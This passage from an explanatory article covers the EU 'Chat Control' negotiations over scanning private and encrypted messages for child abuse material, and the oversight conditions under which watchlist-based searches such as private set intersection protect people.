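The same dispute has held up an EU law against child sexual abuse since May 2022. The European Commission's first draft included scanning encrypted messages on people's devices. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The position the member states adopted in November 2025 no longer required companies to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) objected that it would still reward services for scanning "voluntarily" and penalise those that didn't.

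The remaining argument is largely over who may be searched and for what. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between letting companies scan all their users and making them scan suspects. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others already scan unencrypted messages under a temporary law that runs until April 2028. The member states want to make that permission permanent. Parliament wants to limit searches to particular users and known images, and to require a judge's approval. A round of talks in late September ended without agreement on this point (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

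At least nine governments also want companies to look for new images and for adults grooming children, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). This would make the system harder to oversee. An inspector with legal authority can check a list of known images one by one, but finding new images or grooming requires a model that judges each picture or conversation, so there is no list to inspect.

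The negotiators provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law in June, and the temporary law also excludes them. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that the Irish government, which is chairing the member states' talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on the device (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

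By the same day, 594 researchers had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. They say that image matching is much less precise than its developers first claimed, and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they support limiting searches to suspects a judicial authority has identified. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of abuse, thinks matching known images is effective and compatible with privacy. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the charity told the Irish government children's safety online is at risk unless the EU agrees on the law without delay.

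Both concerns are serious, and Parliament's version comes closest to a watchlist signed by a judge. But it would miss abusers nobody yet suspects, including some that scanning everyone might catch. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December.

### When these designs hold

Limited searches of this kind protect people only if someone independent of the police decides what goes on the list and can inspect it later. The company that holds the data also needs a way to notice misuse, even though it can't read the list. A legal limit on the list's length would help, since an airline can see that a list of 50 names has grown to 5,000. A published code that changes whenever the list does would also help, because outsiders could see that someone had altered the list and ask why.

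The state must also have no easier way to get the same data. If police can buy the passenger list from a broker, private set intersection protects nobody, so the law needs to limit when the state can buy or demand records. People the system flags also need to find out eventually and be able to challenge the result, because a match shows only that two entries are the same, and the watchlist entry may be wrong.

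These conditions are easier to meet for passenger lists than for phones. An airline has lawyers and can refuse to run a search that breaks the rules. A phone's owner usually can't tell what an update makes the phone search for, and the company that wrote the update may be under orders not to disclose it. If the tenant flies to a housing conference in a country that meets the conditions, the city's police will learn of it from the airline only if they have persuaded a judge to approve a search for her name.
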